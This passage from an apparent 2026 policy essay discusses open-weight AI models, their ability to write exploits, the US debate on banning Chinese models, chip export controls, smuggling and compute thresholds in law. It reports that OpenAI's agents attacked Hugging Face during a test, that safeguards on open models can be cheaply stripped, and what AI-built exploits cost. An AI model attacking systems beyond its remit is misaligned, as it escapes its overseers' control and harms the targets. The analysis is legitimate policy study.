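A working system needs spare memory, so a realistic minimum for GLM-5.3 is an ordinary server with eight H100s, which rents for $384 to $800 a day. Lambert's figure, from less than five months earlier, was more than ten times as high. Chip rents rose during 2026, so the saving came entirely from the model being smaller. As Lambert predicted, Kimi K3's size kept some people from running it, but the open model that came closest to Mythos at writing exploits was small.

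The daily rent also overstates the cost of an attack, since one cluster can work on many tasks at once. UK AISI priced some of its hacking tests at the developers' own rates. On tasks that both models always solved, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek's V4-Pro cost $0.28. A long attempt on the simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.6 and $46 with GLM-5.2. Anthropic says that GLM-5.3 Flash, a lighter version, built a reliable attack on the Chrome browser for $20.40. If that figure covers only the successful attempt, as with the $50 run on OpenBSD, the full cost of producing a working attack is higher. An individual could still afford it, let alone a criminal gang, so the expense gave defenders very little extra time.

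Defenders of open models can also reply, though Lambert's April essay does not, that closed services fail to keep out everyone they mean to exclude. In the distillation dispute, Anthropic said it could not keep out competitors who used thousands of fake accounts, so it will not keep out every criminal. This objection is stronger against selling a dangerous model to the public with safeguards than against the original Glasswing programme, which had only about fifty customers, all known to Anthropic. A company can also fix gaps in a closed service after finding them, but it cannot recall weights it has published.

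### Attackers and defenders since the summer

During a security test in July 2026, OpenAI's own closed models attacked Hugging Face, the platform where most developers share open-weight models. Restricting customers' access to a model does not prevent a lab from losing control of its own agents. The Decoder reported that Hugging Face used open-weight models in its defence. The model it chose was GLM-5.2.

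Defenders in that position can run an open model on their own machines. Records of the break-in then stay with them, and they don't have to persuade a provider that the malicious code they are asking about is somebody else's. Anthropic set up its verification programme partly because its safeguards were hindering legitimate security work. Z.ai made access for defenders its main argument for GLM-5.3. According to the journalists Baptista and Chen, it said that open-source developers and small security teams should have advanced defensive tools, and that a few closed-model companies shouldn't control them.

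The same qualities suit attackers. On 24 November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents (CyberScoop, *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, 2026). The attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access to other models. The timing fits the release of GLM-5.3 at the end of August, but open weights can't explain the whole rise because some attackers used resold access. The agency also said that the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent rather than new in kind, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them.

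Early in October, Lambert went further than he had in April. He wrote that the world would have been "more or less fine" even if Anthropic had accidentally released the Mythos weights, because GLM-5.3 had been out for over a month and little had changed. By the end of the month he was less sure. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stands by his view but says he is nervous about it, and that "fine" understates the turbulence for anyone who was not expecting any. He still thinks most of the harm has fallen on companies running large digital services, whose staff are working hard to contain it. An exploit is also only one part of an attack. To use the Firefox flaw that Epoch AI demonstrated, an attacker would have to set up a malicious website and get people to visit it.

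His comparison is flawed because the quiet September he cites came after the makers of the major browsers and operating systems had spent five months repairing their software with Mythos. An open release in April would have come before almost all of those repairs, and attackers and defenders would have started on the same day. A calm month after GLM-5.3 is therefore weak evidence that the restriction was unnecessary, and could equally mean that it worked. The later rise in attacks suggests that the repairs were unfinished when GLM-5.3 came out.

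## Washington's 2026 debate on banning Chinese open models

A lab can restrict its own model, but it can't control what Moonshot or Z.ai publishes. In July 2026 officials in Washington considered banning Chinese open-weight models, but they dropped the idea within weeks, at least for the time being. People on both sides often failed to distinguish four measures that would work very differently: banning the use of a model, banning its release, testing it before release, and limiting what the government buys.

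### From the June talks to the reports of a ban

Officials had already considered four such measures in 2025, according to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026). The Commerce Department thought about adding several Chinese labs to its Entity List, a trade blacklist, and also drafted rules under its powers to protect supply chains. The NSA and the White House's cyber office considered a public warning. The White House considered letting American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for any breach. Officials who feared stifling innovation stopped all four measures, but some of those officials had left by the summer of 2026.

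In June 2026 the administration focused mainly on closed models. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) reports that President Trump signed an executive order that month giving the government access to certain models in the 30 days before release. At a White House meeting on 9 June, a representative of Reflection AI argued that open models should get capability-based exemptions from the testing programme. Lambert, who quotes a press account of the meeting, points out that Reflection had not yet released a model.

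Three days later the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before any foreigner could use Claude Mythos 5 or Fable 5, even inside the United States. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) reports that Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. They stayed off for nearly three weeks. An order like this could not work on an open-weight model.

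The administration also wanted to avoid friction with Beijing, so it held off on adding DeepSeek and more than a hundred other Chinese companies to the Entity List after an interagency panel approved the additions in June (Stan, 2026, *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*).

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July, and four days later Axios reported that a ban was possible again. The White House chief of staff and the Treasury and Commerce secretaries spent several weeks discussing sanctions, a blacklist, and a rule against American cloud companies doing business with Chinese developers of open models, according to a New York Times investigation summarised in The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*. In public, officials defended open weights in general but accused Moonshot of theft by distillation. Axios' *White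 House draws new AI line on China* (2026) quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying that sanctions and Entity List designations "will be on the table" for companies that did this.

### The letter of 24 July

On 24 July Nvidia's Jensen Huang used his first post on X to share an open letter against restrictions, which also appeared as Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The letter makes four main arguments.

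The first concerns competition. When many organisations can adapt a strong model, they compete in chips, cloud services and applications as well as in models, which lowers prices. American developers were using the cheap alternatives. Mozilla, which signed the letter, found that seven of the ten most used models on OpenRouter that August were Chinese open-weight models.

Open weights also give customers control. A company can keep its data on its own machines, adapt the model, and avoid depending on one supplier. The three weeks in June when Anthropic's customers lost Fable 5 are probably the best example of why this control matters, though the letter does not mention them.

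The third argument is that outsiders can study an open model, find its weaknesses and develop safeguards, as programmers do with open-source software. This is only partly convincing. A programmer can read source code and correct the faulty line, but researchers can interpret a model's weights only to a limited extent.

Finally, the letter warns that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure, and that defenders need tools as capable as the attackers'. Hugging Face's experience during the July break-in supports this. According to Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models*, the company turned to GLM-5.2 only after a closed American model's safeguards misclassified its request as a hacking attempt and blocked it.

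The letter admits that developers lose control of weights once they are public, and that modified versions are hard to trace. It asks for protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". That rule is sensible for products that can be recalled, but developers cannot recall published weights after a harm has been demonstrated.

The text never mentions China, although the proposal it responded to concerned only Chinese models. This presumably made it easier to sign. At first 179 companies signed, and the total later passed 200. Many had something to gain. Nvidia sells chips to anyone who runs a model, Microsoft and Google sell access to open models through their clouds, and Meta and Reflection publish their own. DoorDash signed while two House committees were investigating its use of Kimi. SpaceX also signed, and it now owns Anysphere, which built one of its coding models on Kimi. Lambert's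 own publication, Interconnects, was another signatory.

OpenAI is the most surprising name on the list because the Times reported that it and Anthropic had both pushed for restrictions on Chinese rivals. Yet the day before the letter appeared, OpenAI's Greg Brockman told journalists that "having more models is a good thing", according to Fortune's *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (2026). OpenAI and Google added their names over the following weekend. Christopher Padilla, a former Commerce Department official, called the dispute a "cage fight" that was mostly about money and market power. He may well be right about the motives, but that doesn't settle whether the arguments are correct.

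### Anthropic's statement of 27 July

Anthropic was now the only leading lab that had not signed. David Sacks, an outside AI adviser to the White House, was among those accusing it of using safety to protect its business. Dario Amodei replied in Anthropic's statement of 27 July, the day Moonshot released K3's weights. He wrote that the company had never advocated banning open-weight models, and called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good".

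An anonymous source had told Axios that leading labs or their allies approached the administration every three to five months with an idea for banning open models. The source named no company, so the claim does not directly contradict Amodei. The Times report does not either, because he openly supports restrictions on Chinese developers that fall short of a ban.

Amodei's main fear is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful AI than the United States and use it for military superiority or repression. This could happen whether or not the model is open, and the most dangerous model might be trained in secret and given only to the army. His second fear is that people will use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or that the models themselves will behave dangerously. He thinks open weights make this worse, but that banning American businesses from using them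 would not help, since "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses".

Attackers broke into several of South Korea's largest banks in late September and early October 2026, using a Chinese open-source hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model, according to public accounts cited by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026). An American ban on business use of Chinese open models would not have affected the attackers.

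Instead of a ban, Amodei wants tighter chip controls, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory testing of every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, for cyber, biological and alignment risks. The industry proposals he welcomes would exempt less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities. He leaves open whether a dangerous model could be made safe enough to publish, and mentions one promising method, training models in separable modules, which AE Studio and Anthropic have researched.

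He agrees with much of the letter but disputes its claim that broad access helps defenders more than attackers. His main counterexample is biology, where a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon using widely available materials, while defending against it would take years even in the best case. He cites Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to develop Covid vaccines.

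The lag between closed and open models offers less protection here than it does with software. Browser makers can repair a flaw and update most users within weeks, so the few months Anthropic gained by restricting Mythos were useful. Six months would not be nearly enough to develop, manufacture and distribute a vaccine. Amodei offers no evidence that any current model has this ability, and he says tests should settle the question. But if one did, its developer would need to withhold it for much longer than followers have so far taken to catch up.

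### Lambert's case against a ban in one country

Two weeks before the industry letter, Lambert explained why he thought a ban would fail. He expected the government to ban or indefinitely delay any open model clearly more capable than GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 or GLM-5.2, and thought open models had about six months before that happened.

He argues that unless China bans the same models, malicious users in America can still easily obtain them. If only the United States acts, developers elsewhere will keep training and publishing new ones. The ban would stop American companies from hosting, adapting and building on open models, but it would not stop criminals. In his view, only a global agreement could limit open models, and the world was not close to one.

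The first part doesn't depend on how many GPUs anyone has, because a single published copy is enough. The second part does, because it assumes that some developer outside the agreement can build the next model. If 20,000 GPUs are sufficient, several dozen organisations could build it, and the agreement would have to cover many countries. If it takes several hundred thousand, almost all the candidates are in the United States and China, and a deal between those two governments might be enough.

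Such a deal is unlikely soon, but Beijing's position is less fixed than Lambert's argument suggests. Xi Jinping told a Shanghai conference on 17 July that countries should encourage open source and that AI should be secure and controllable. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, concludes that the government has not yet decided how to balance these goals. In October the government proposed limits on exporting certain advanced AI models. China could therefore stop supplying its strongest open models for its own reasons, without a treaty.

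Lambert also objects that closed models are not as secure as their developers imply. He notes that members of a Discord chat group gained access to Mythos while Anthropic was still limiting it to a small private test.

His argument has held up better than his forecast. Nearly five months later, Washington had imposed no limit of the kind he expected. He had suggested that a strong American open model would calm the debate, and several came out that autumn.

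### Whether mandatory testing amounts to a ban

Amodei's critics were not reassured. Masnick (2026) titled his article *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, and the rest of the headline charges that the company wants to ban everything that makes such models good. Just Security's article calls Anthropic's position an indirect way of eliminating its main open competitors. The article's main objection is that officials could approve open models from Nvidia or Mistral while using unproven allegations of copying through distillation to keep out Chinese ones.

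The case against testing is about delay. Lambert expects a government review to move more slowly for open models than for closed ones, partly because closed models are easier to secure and partly because their developers have better lobbyists. Models improve so quickly that a delay of several months can make a new one commercially worthless.

A testing rule that applies equally to open and closed models could still prohibit an open model while allowing an equally capable closed one. Suppose both can write working exploits. The closed developer can add safeguards, monitor its customers and show the examiners that its product refuses dangerous requests. The open developer can add the same safeguards, but the House committee reports that users can strip them from Z.ai's newest model for a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. The open model would therefore fail if examiners tested it with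 its safeguards removed, which is the realistic condition for open weights.

Just Security's article nevertheless supports making testing a condition of entering the American market. It notes that China already requires foreign and domestic developers to submit models for screening before offering them to the public, though the screening mostly concerns political content. American testers examined K3 before its weights came out, so testing a Chinese open model is feasible. The article favors testing by a neutral international body whose results every government would accept. Amodei likewise says that testing would have to be global to be effective, and he hopes China would join because it has its own reasons to fear biological weapons.

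The critics are right that testing would amount to a ban on releasing the most capable open models, but most open models would fall below any reasonable threshold and could still be released. A model like GLM-5.3, which nearly matches the original Mythos at writing exploits, would probably fail a strict test. Anyone who wants such a test should acknowledge that it would ban some models. A low threshold or a slow examiner would extend the ban to many harmless models, and Amodei's statement gives no threshold and no deadline for the examiners.

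### What Washington did from August to December

The administration changed course after the industry protested and turned to making American models more competitive, according to the Times, but it did not announce a decision against a ban. On 4 August the White House showed the leading companies its voluntary testing framework, which applies to closed American models with the most advanced hacking abilities. The framework states that nothing in it should restrict open models after their release, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). Xinhua's sources said that officials might still review an open model after a breakthrough in its capabilities.

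The tests were not mandatory and did not cover open models, so Amodei got neither of his conditions. Reflection AI got more than the exemption it had asked for in June.

In late July, the Department of Homeland Security had already ordered civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products, including other companies' products developed with them, and to stop buying them. The order became public only on 19 October, according to Chan's *DeepSeek fires back at U.S. federal agency ban* (2026). China's foreign ministry accused Washington of stretching the concept of national security too far. A pending bill, the No Adversarial AI Act, would extend the prohibition to every model from a foreign adversary, according to the Select Committee on the CCP's *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (2026).

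By November, officials were considering a rule requiring American companies to disclose their use of Chinese models. Airbnb, for example, would have to say on its website that its customer service agent uses Alibaba's Qwen. AsiaOne's *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026), a Reuters story, describes the rule as a way to discourage use of the models without angering industry or Beijing. The story also discloses that Reuters' parent company uses Qwen.

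On 20 November the two House committees published the results of their investigation. The committees compare Chinese models to Huawei's network equipment, which Congress heard warnings about in 2012 and later spent $5 billion to replace. They argue that a model is harder to remove than a radio on a cell tower, because companies can adapt it, rename it and build it into other products. Smalley (2026) reports in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* that their 12 recommendations include barring Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive parts of critical infrastructure, and requiring a list of the models in each product.

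The comparison with Huawei works for dependence, since a business that builds on Kimi may find it expensive to switch. It is weaker for spying, because a company can run a downloaded model on its own servers without sending any data to China. However, the committees warn that ordinary tests may miss unwanted behaviour trained into the model.

The administration had still not banned Chinese open models by early December, but it had put more pressure on their developers in other ways, including a November Commerce Department rule on access to chips.

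### Four measures and the compute claim

| Measure | Whom an American rule would bind | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Banning use | American companies and cloud providers | Not adopted; officials were considering disclosure instead |
| Banning release | Developers under American law | Not adopted |
| Testing before release | Developers under American law, and foreign ones that want access to the market | Voluntary, for closed American models only |
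| Limiting government purchases | Federal agencies and their suppliers | In force for DeepSeek at civilian agencies; a bill would cover other Chinese models |

How much each of these could achieve depends partly on whether the compute claim is true. If it is, dozens of organisations could replace any model Washington suppressed. If it is false, only a few American companies can reach the frontier, and everyone else gets there months later, if at all.

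A ban on use would be hard to enforce whether or not the claim is true, because a company can download the weights and run them privately. Officials could more easily stop the big cloud providers from offering Chinese models. Adding a developer to the Entity List may do little by itself, since Z.ai is on the list and Hugging Face still used its model. If the claim is true, a ban on use would do fairly little harm to American companies, since American entrants could soon build equally good open models, but it would not keep dangerous abilities from criminals. If the claim is false, American companies would lose tools that are hard to replace. But the ban might then reduce the danger somewhat, because the few Chinese developers near the frontier publish partly to reach American customers and would have less reason to publish. State support could keep them publishing anyway.

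A ban on release would be nearly useless if the claim is true. Meta, Amazon and Reflection would stop publishing, but foreign developers would continue, and Americans would depend on Chinese open models more than before. If the claim is false, this measure could work best, because every company able to reach the frontier would be subject to American law. It could keep a new ability out of publicly downloadable models until foreign developers caught up, which has recently taken about six months. At present the ban would change little, because none of those companies has published its best model. It would mainly prevent one of them from doing so later.

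If the claim is true, testing would still be useful because it warns defenders. The British and American institutes published their findings on K3's hacking abilities four days before Moonshot released the weights. But an American examiner could not stop a foreign developer from publishing a model that failed, so Amodei's condition that testing be global would become essential. If the claim is false, there are few labs to examine and nearly all are within an American examiner's reach, so a national test could delay the first public release of a dangerous ability. That delay could be long enough to matter for software, but probably not for biology unless the trailing labs agreed to the same tests.

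Limits on government purchases have much the same effect whether or not the claim about GPUs is true. They can protect government data and reduce dependence on Chinese suppliers, but they do not affect attackers. They may also influence private companies, because software firms that want federal customers have to check what their products contain. Experts quoted in The Star's *Washington’s DeepSeek ban may deter US firms from adopting Chinese AI models* (2026) expect the DeepSeek order to have this effect. The limits are narrow so far. In September, when the DeepSeek order was already in force, Reuters found that a federal website for searching proposed regulations was running on an Alibaba model.

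## Export controls and legal compute thresholds

The older US policy controls chips rather than models. Anyone can copy a published model for almost nothing, unlike a GPU. *Global Compute and National Security* (Egan, 2025), written for the think tank CNAS, argues that computing power is much easier to control than algorithms or know-how because it is physical and comes from a narrow supply chain. Nvidia designs most AI chips, TSMC in Taiwan makes nearly all the advanced ones, and TSMC depends on machines that only the Dutch company ASML sells.

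A cluster of 20,000 H100s needs 28 megawatts and would cost about $600 million to buy, assuming $30,000 a chip. Defenders of open models take these figures as evidence that dozens of organisations can enter. The main counter-argument is that a government has a good chance of noticing an order of that size and perhaps stopping it, because the chips have to come from one of a few suppliers and go into a building with a large power connection. Nobody could hide a million-GPU site, which draws 1.4 gigawatts, but 20,000 GPUs are harder to spot because plenty of ordinary data centres draw 28 megawatts.

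### What China may buy and make

American rules rate a chip by its total processing performance (TPP), its peak speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. The H100 and H200 both score about 15,800 (989 × 16), and the B200, from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, scores about 36,000. Until January 2026 the government presumed it would refuse any licence to sell such chips to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced this with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. That includes the H200 but not the Blackwell generation.

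The exporter has to certify that the exports will not delay deliveries to American customers, and that it will ship less than half as much of the product to China as to customers in the United States. An independent American laboratory has to test the chips, and the buyer has to screen anyone who uses them remotely. Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries still face a presumption of denial.

Beijing also limits these purchases. It let in the first H200s in August under its own import licences (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). American licences allowed each buyer up to about 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, then stopped. Its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, gave no reason (Reuters, 2026, *Nvidia stops shipping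 US-approved AI chips to China*). At $30,000 a chip, that quarter's sales would have supplied four clusters of 20,000 chips.

China's own chip industry is growing but small. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper, cites an analysis that puts Huawei's output at 4% of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2% in 2027, measured in total processing performance (TPP). Chinese factories cannot buy ASML's most advanced machines and struggle to make the fast memory that AI chips need. Even so, if Nvidia made 10 million H100-equivalents in 2026, half of what all chip makers together had sold by the end of 2025, Huawei would make 400,000. That is enough for twenty clusters of 20,000, the low end of the claim.

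### Smuggling and the Senate hearing

On 3 December 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). He had never acknowledged this before, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). Huang maintained that Nvidia had complied with the export controls.

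Senators mainly wanted to know how many chips had gone to Megaspeed, a Singapore company that American officials suspect of passing them to China. Huang did not give a number. McGuire (2026), in *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, describes how the company got started. In October 2023 the Commerce Department banned sales of advanced chips to companies headquartered in China, wherever they operated. Three weeks later Megaspeed's ownership moved to a new Singapore entity, and four days after that Nvidia certified Megaspeed as a cloud provider. Megaspeed had no customers and ended 2023 with $5.7 million in cash, yet it secured Alibaba as its main customer and spent billions in borrowed money on AI chips. Nvidia reportedly put it on an internal "do not sell" list in June 2025, but other Nvidia customers kept supplying it. Huang said he hadn't known that Megaspeed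 was diverting chips and could not answer for his customers' sales. McGuire considers the case at least a massive compliance failure, and a reason not to leave enforcement to the seller.

The best public estimate, from SemiAnalysis's *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), is that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have been smuggled into China. At the 1.4 kilowatts per H100 used above, that is about a million H100s, or the equivalent of more if many of the chips are Blackwells. Epoch AI's figure for China, also roughly a million, excludes smuggled chips, so smuggling may have about doubled the country's supply.

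Customs records provide some of the evidence of chip smuggling. China reports importing 75 times as much server value from Taiwan as Taiwan reports sending there. China records where goods were made and Taiwan records where it shipped them, so a Taiwanese server that goes through Malaysia appears only in China's figure. Ordinary servers, which are legal to sell, account for some of the difference. But the servers arriving through Malaysia and Indonesia cost $350,000 to $450,000 each on average, about the price of a server with eight advanced GPUs. Nanos and colleagues count at least $11 billion of this trade in 2026. If all of it paid for such servers at $400,000 each, it bought about 220,000 GPUs. Outsiders can't check the 1.5 gigawatts because SemiAnalysis sells its data to investors and keeps most of it private. But the customs figures alone suggest that smugglers have moved enough chips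 for several clusters of 20,000.

### Renting chips abroad

A Chinese developer could also avoid the controls by renting chips. Until November 2026, the rules covered the sale of a chip but not its use over the internet. Anthropic cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance trained their main models in Southeast Asian data centres. In Hendrix (2026), *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, complains of the same practice in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand.

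A rule that took effect on 19 November requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre in the world that provides more than 12 million TPP (about 760 H100s) to companies headquartered in China. The limit applies to the combined total of data centres networked to work as one (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). Shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence as well, although American companies that file monthly reports are exempt (Stan, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, 2026).

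A cluster of 760 H100s running at 40% of peak would take four months to repeat the pretraining of DeepSeek's V3 and more than five years to match a 90-day run on 20,000 H100s. If officials can enforce the rule, it will therefore stop Chinese developers from training anything near the frontier in rented foreign data centres without a licence. It is too early to tell whether they can. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence. But Nanos and colleagues cite reports that Nvidia has already told its manufacturers to halt shipments of AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries.

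The rule also does not stop a Chinese company from building a data centre in the United States and using it from abroad, because selling chips within the United States is not an export. McGuire suspects that Megaspeed got some of its chips through a blacklisted Chinese server maker's American affiliate, which could buy them without a licence for the same reason.

| China's sources of compute | Estimate | Position in early December 2026 |
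|---|---|---|
| Chips that Chinese companies own, excluding smuggled ones | About 1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 | |
| Licensed H200s and similar chips | Perhaps 80,000 in the quarter to 25 October | Nvidia has stopped shipping |
| Smuggled Nvidia chips | More than 1.5 gigawatts, or about a million H100s | Under investigation in Congress |
| Huawei's production | 4% of Nvidia's in 2026 | Growing more slowly than Nvidia's |
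| Chips rented abroad | Unknown | Licence required; existing sites have until February |

The controls have not kept Chinese developers below 20,000 GPUs, as Kimi K3 shows, so if that many were enough to match the leading labs, the controls would already have failed. They do seem to have kept every Chinese developer far below a million. China's entire supply, including smuggled chips, is probably no more than a few times what OpenAI alone was using at the end of 2025, and many companies have to share it.

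### Anthropic's lead of 12 to 24 months

Anthropic's paper, published in May 2026, describes two scenarios for 2028. In one, the United States has stopped most smuggling, remote access and large-scale distillation, and its models are 12 to 24 months ahead of China's. If an American lab then releases a model as big an advance as Mythos was, China has nothing similar until 2029 or 2030. In the other, those routes stay open, and Chinese models are only a few months behind.

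Anthropic argues that Chinese labs have the talent, energy and data they need but lack the chips, and have stayed close only by getting around the rules. It cites a study estimating that tighter controls would give the United States about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector. Chinese executives also describe chips as the constraint. Egan quotes DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, as saying that his company's problem is the ban on advanced chips and has never been money.

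The growth rates given earlier offer a rough check on the 12 to 24 months. If leader and follower improve at the same rate, the follower reaches the leader's present level after

lag in years = log(compute ratio) ÷ log(yearly growth in compute × yearly gain in efficiency)

Training compute at the frontier has grown four- to fivefold a year. Egan cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given ability halves every eight months, a 2.8-fold efficiency gain a year; Amodei guessed the gain was fourfold. At these rates, an elevenfold disadvantage in compute gives a lag of 10 to 12 months, at or just below the bottom of Anthropic's range. If distillation cuts the compute the follower needs by a factor of three to six, the lag falls to between two and six months, close to what most of the tests found. A lag of 24 months would require a compute disadvantage of more than a hundredfold.

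The formula is crude because it assumes that national totals translate directly into the size of training runs. Still, it suggests that chip controls would achieve even a 12-month lead only if combined with effective limits on distillation, as Anthropic recommends. Anthropic would probably reply that the advantage compounds, because more compute allows more experiments, which lead to better algorithms, and strong models increasingly help to build their successors. If so, the leader's efficiency would improve faster than the follower's, and the formula would understate the lag.

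In the paper, Anthropic answers two objections to the controls. The first is that they push China to build its own chip industry. Anthropic replies that Beijing was spending heavily on chips years before the controls and still can't make enough. The second is that scarcity forces Chinese engineers to invent more efficient methods. Anthropic agrees that it does, but says the efficiency gains have not made up for the missing compute. Both answers are reasonable for the next two years. The first answer is weaker over a longer period, because a single Chinese state fund is putting close to $100 billion into the chip industry, according to Egan.

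Egan supports controls on China but warns that relying too heavily on restrictions could alienate allies and encourage them to look for suppliers outside the United States. She would combine stricter enforcement with more sales of American computing to friendly countries.

The biggest limitation of chip controls for open models is that they apply to China but not to Amazon, Meta or Reflection, which have all published strong weights and can buy as many chips as they can afford. Amazon's Ergo was probably less than eight months behind the closed models on software tasks. A two-year American lead over China would therefore not mean that the public waits two years for an equally capable open model, unless American companies stop publishing their best work.

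### The thresholds in the law

Some laws regulate domestic developers according to how much compute they use. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, regardless of the developer's revenue. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks. It must also test the model for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents.

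Below that line, the Act has lighter rules for open models. Developers who publish the weights under a free and open licence, along with information about the model's design and use, don't have to prepare the technical documentation that closed developers must prepare for regulators and customers. They still have to respect copyright and summarise the model's training data. Above 10²⁵ FLOP, open developers lose the exemption and have the same duties as other developers. According to *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), an industry code that helps companies comply also covers both kinds of model, but for open developers it focuses on safeguards before release.

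California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. They must publish a report with each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. Those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, uses the same compute and revenue thresholds but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. Neither law exempts open models or requires developers to get permission before releasing them.

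A training run on 20,000 H100s at 40% of peak throughput passes the European threshold after 15 days and reaches the American one after about 146. A 90-day run is therefore subject to the duties in Europe but not in California or New York. The next table applies both thresholds to the estimates from earlier sections.

| Training run | Estimated FLOP | Above 10²⁵ (EU) | Above 10²⁶ (California, New York) |
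|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | No | No |
| Kimi K2.5 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | No | No |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro, pretraining only | 9.7 × 10²⁴ | Just below | No |
| Inkling, pretraining only | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | Yes | No |
| Kimi K3, pretraining only | 2.1 to 2.8 × 10²⁵ | Yes | No |
| 20,000 H100s for 90 days | 6 × 10²⁵ | Yes | No |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁶ | Yes | Yes |
| GPT-6 Astra | About 7 × 10²⁶ | Yes | Yes |

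The American compute threshold separates closed models from open-weight ones almost perfectly, although it was not designed to. Every open-weight model in the table used less than a third of the compute needed to reach it. V4-Pro's pre-training compute was so close to the European threshold that post-training probably pushed the total above it.

The revenue test excludes some developers that can afford very large runs. The 146-day run would cost about $140 million in rent, which a start-up can pay with investors' money. Reflection, with its $7.3 billion of computing deals, could train well past 10²⁶ FLOP and still avoid the heavier duties if its revenue stayed below $500 million.

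### How the thresholds age

A fixed compute threshold becomes less effective as training becomes more efficient. At the halving rate Egan cites, by December 2026 a developer could use about 9 × 10²³ FLOP to match a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP in August 2024, when the AI Act became law. Kimi K2.5 matched Grok 4 on Epoch AI's index, although its training compute was below Europe's threshold and Grok 4's was five times California's higher one.

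This matters most for dangerous abilities, such as GLM-5.3's skill at writing exploits. Z.ai's compute is unknown, but if 5 to 10% of the model's 320 billion parameters are active for each token and Z.ai pretrained it on 33 trillion tokens, pretraining took between 3 and 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. GLM-5.3, the most dangerous open model of 2026, could therefore fall below all three thresholds unless reinforcement learning added enough compute to cross one.

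Thresholds can also become too broad over time. As chips get cheaper, more developers cross a fixed threshold with models that are well behind the frontier and probably harmless. Lowering the threshold to catch GLM-5.3 would bring in many of these models. Both problems arise because compute is only a proxy for what a model can do. Its advantage is that developers know the figure before training starts, when there is no model to test.

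The European Commission can change the EU's compute threshold, and it can also designate a model below it as a systemic risk because of the model's abilities or number of users. A developer whose model is above the threshold can argue that it is safe enough to be exempt. California has to review its definitions every year from 2027.

### Distillation and later training

European law counts the compute a developer uses for pretraining, generating synthetic data and fine-tuning, but not the compute someone else used to train the model that generated the data. If distillation cuts the compute needed by a factor of three to six, a student model trained with just under 10²⁵ FLOP could match a model that took 3 to 6 × 10²⁵. The bill New York's legislature passed in June 2025 addressed this gap by also covering models distilled from a frontier model at a compute cost of more than $5 million. California's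 law, which the final New York act largely follows, has no such clause.

Reinforcement learning by the original developer counts toward the total and can be a large part of it. Reflection's main reinforcement learning run for Beam took about 16 million H100-hours. Even at 20% of peak throughput, that is 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, enough to exceed the European threshold without any pretraining. Outsiders have trouble checking such figures because few developers disclose how many attempts their models made during reinforcement learning.

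Counting training compute becomes less useful when another company continues the training. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model normally becomes responsible for it as a new provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the compute used for the original. DeepSeek used only about 5% of V3's training compute to turn it into R1. A company that modified a downloaded model on that scale could greatly improve the model's reasoning without taking on the original developer's duties. California counts the developer's own reinforcement learning, along with the original training, towards its threshold of 10²⁶ operations, but an extra 5% would push few open models over that threshold.

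### Developers in other countries

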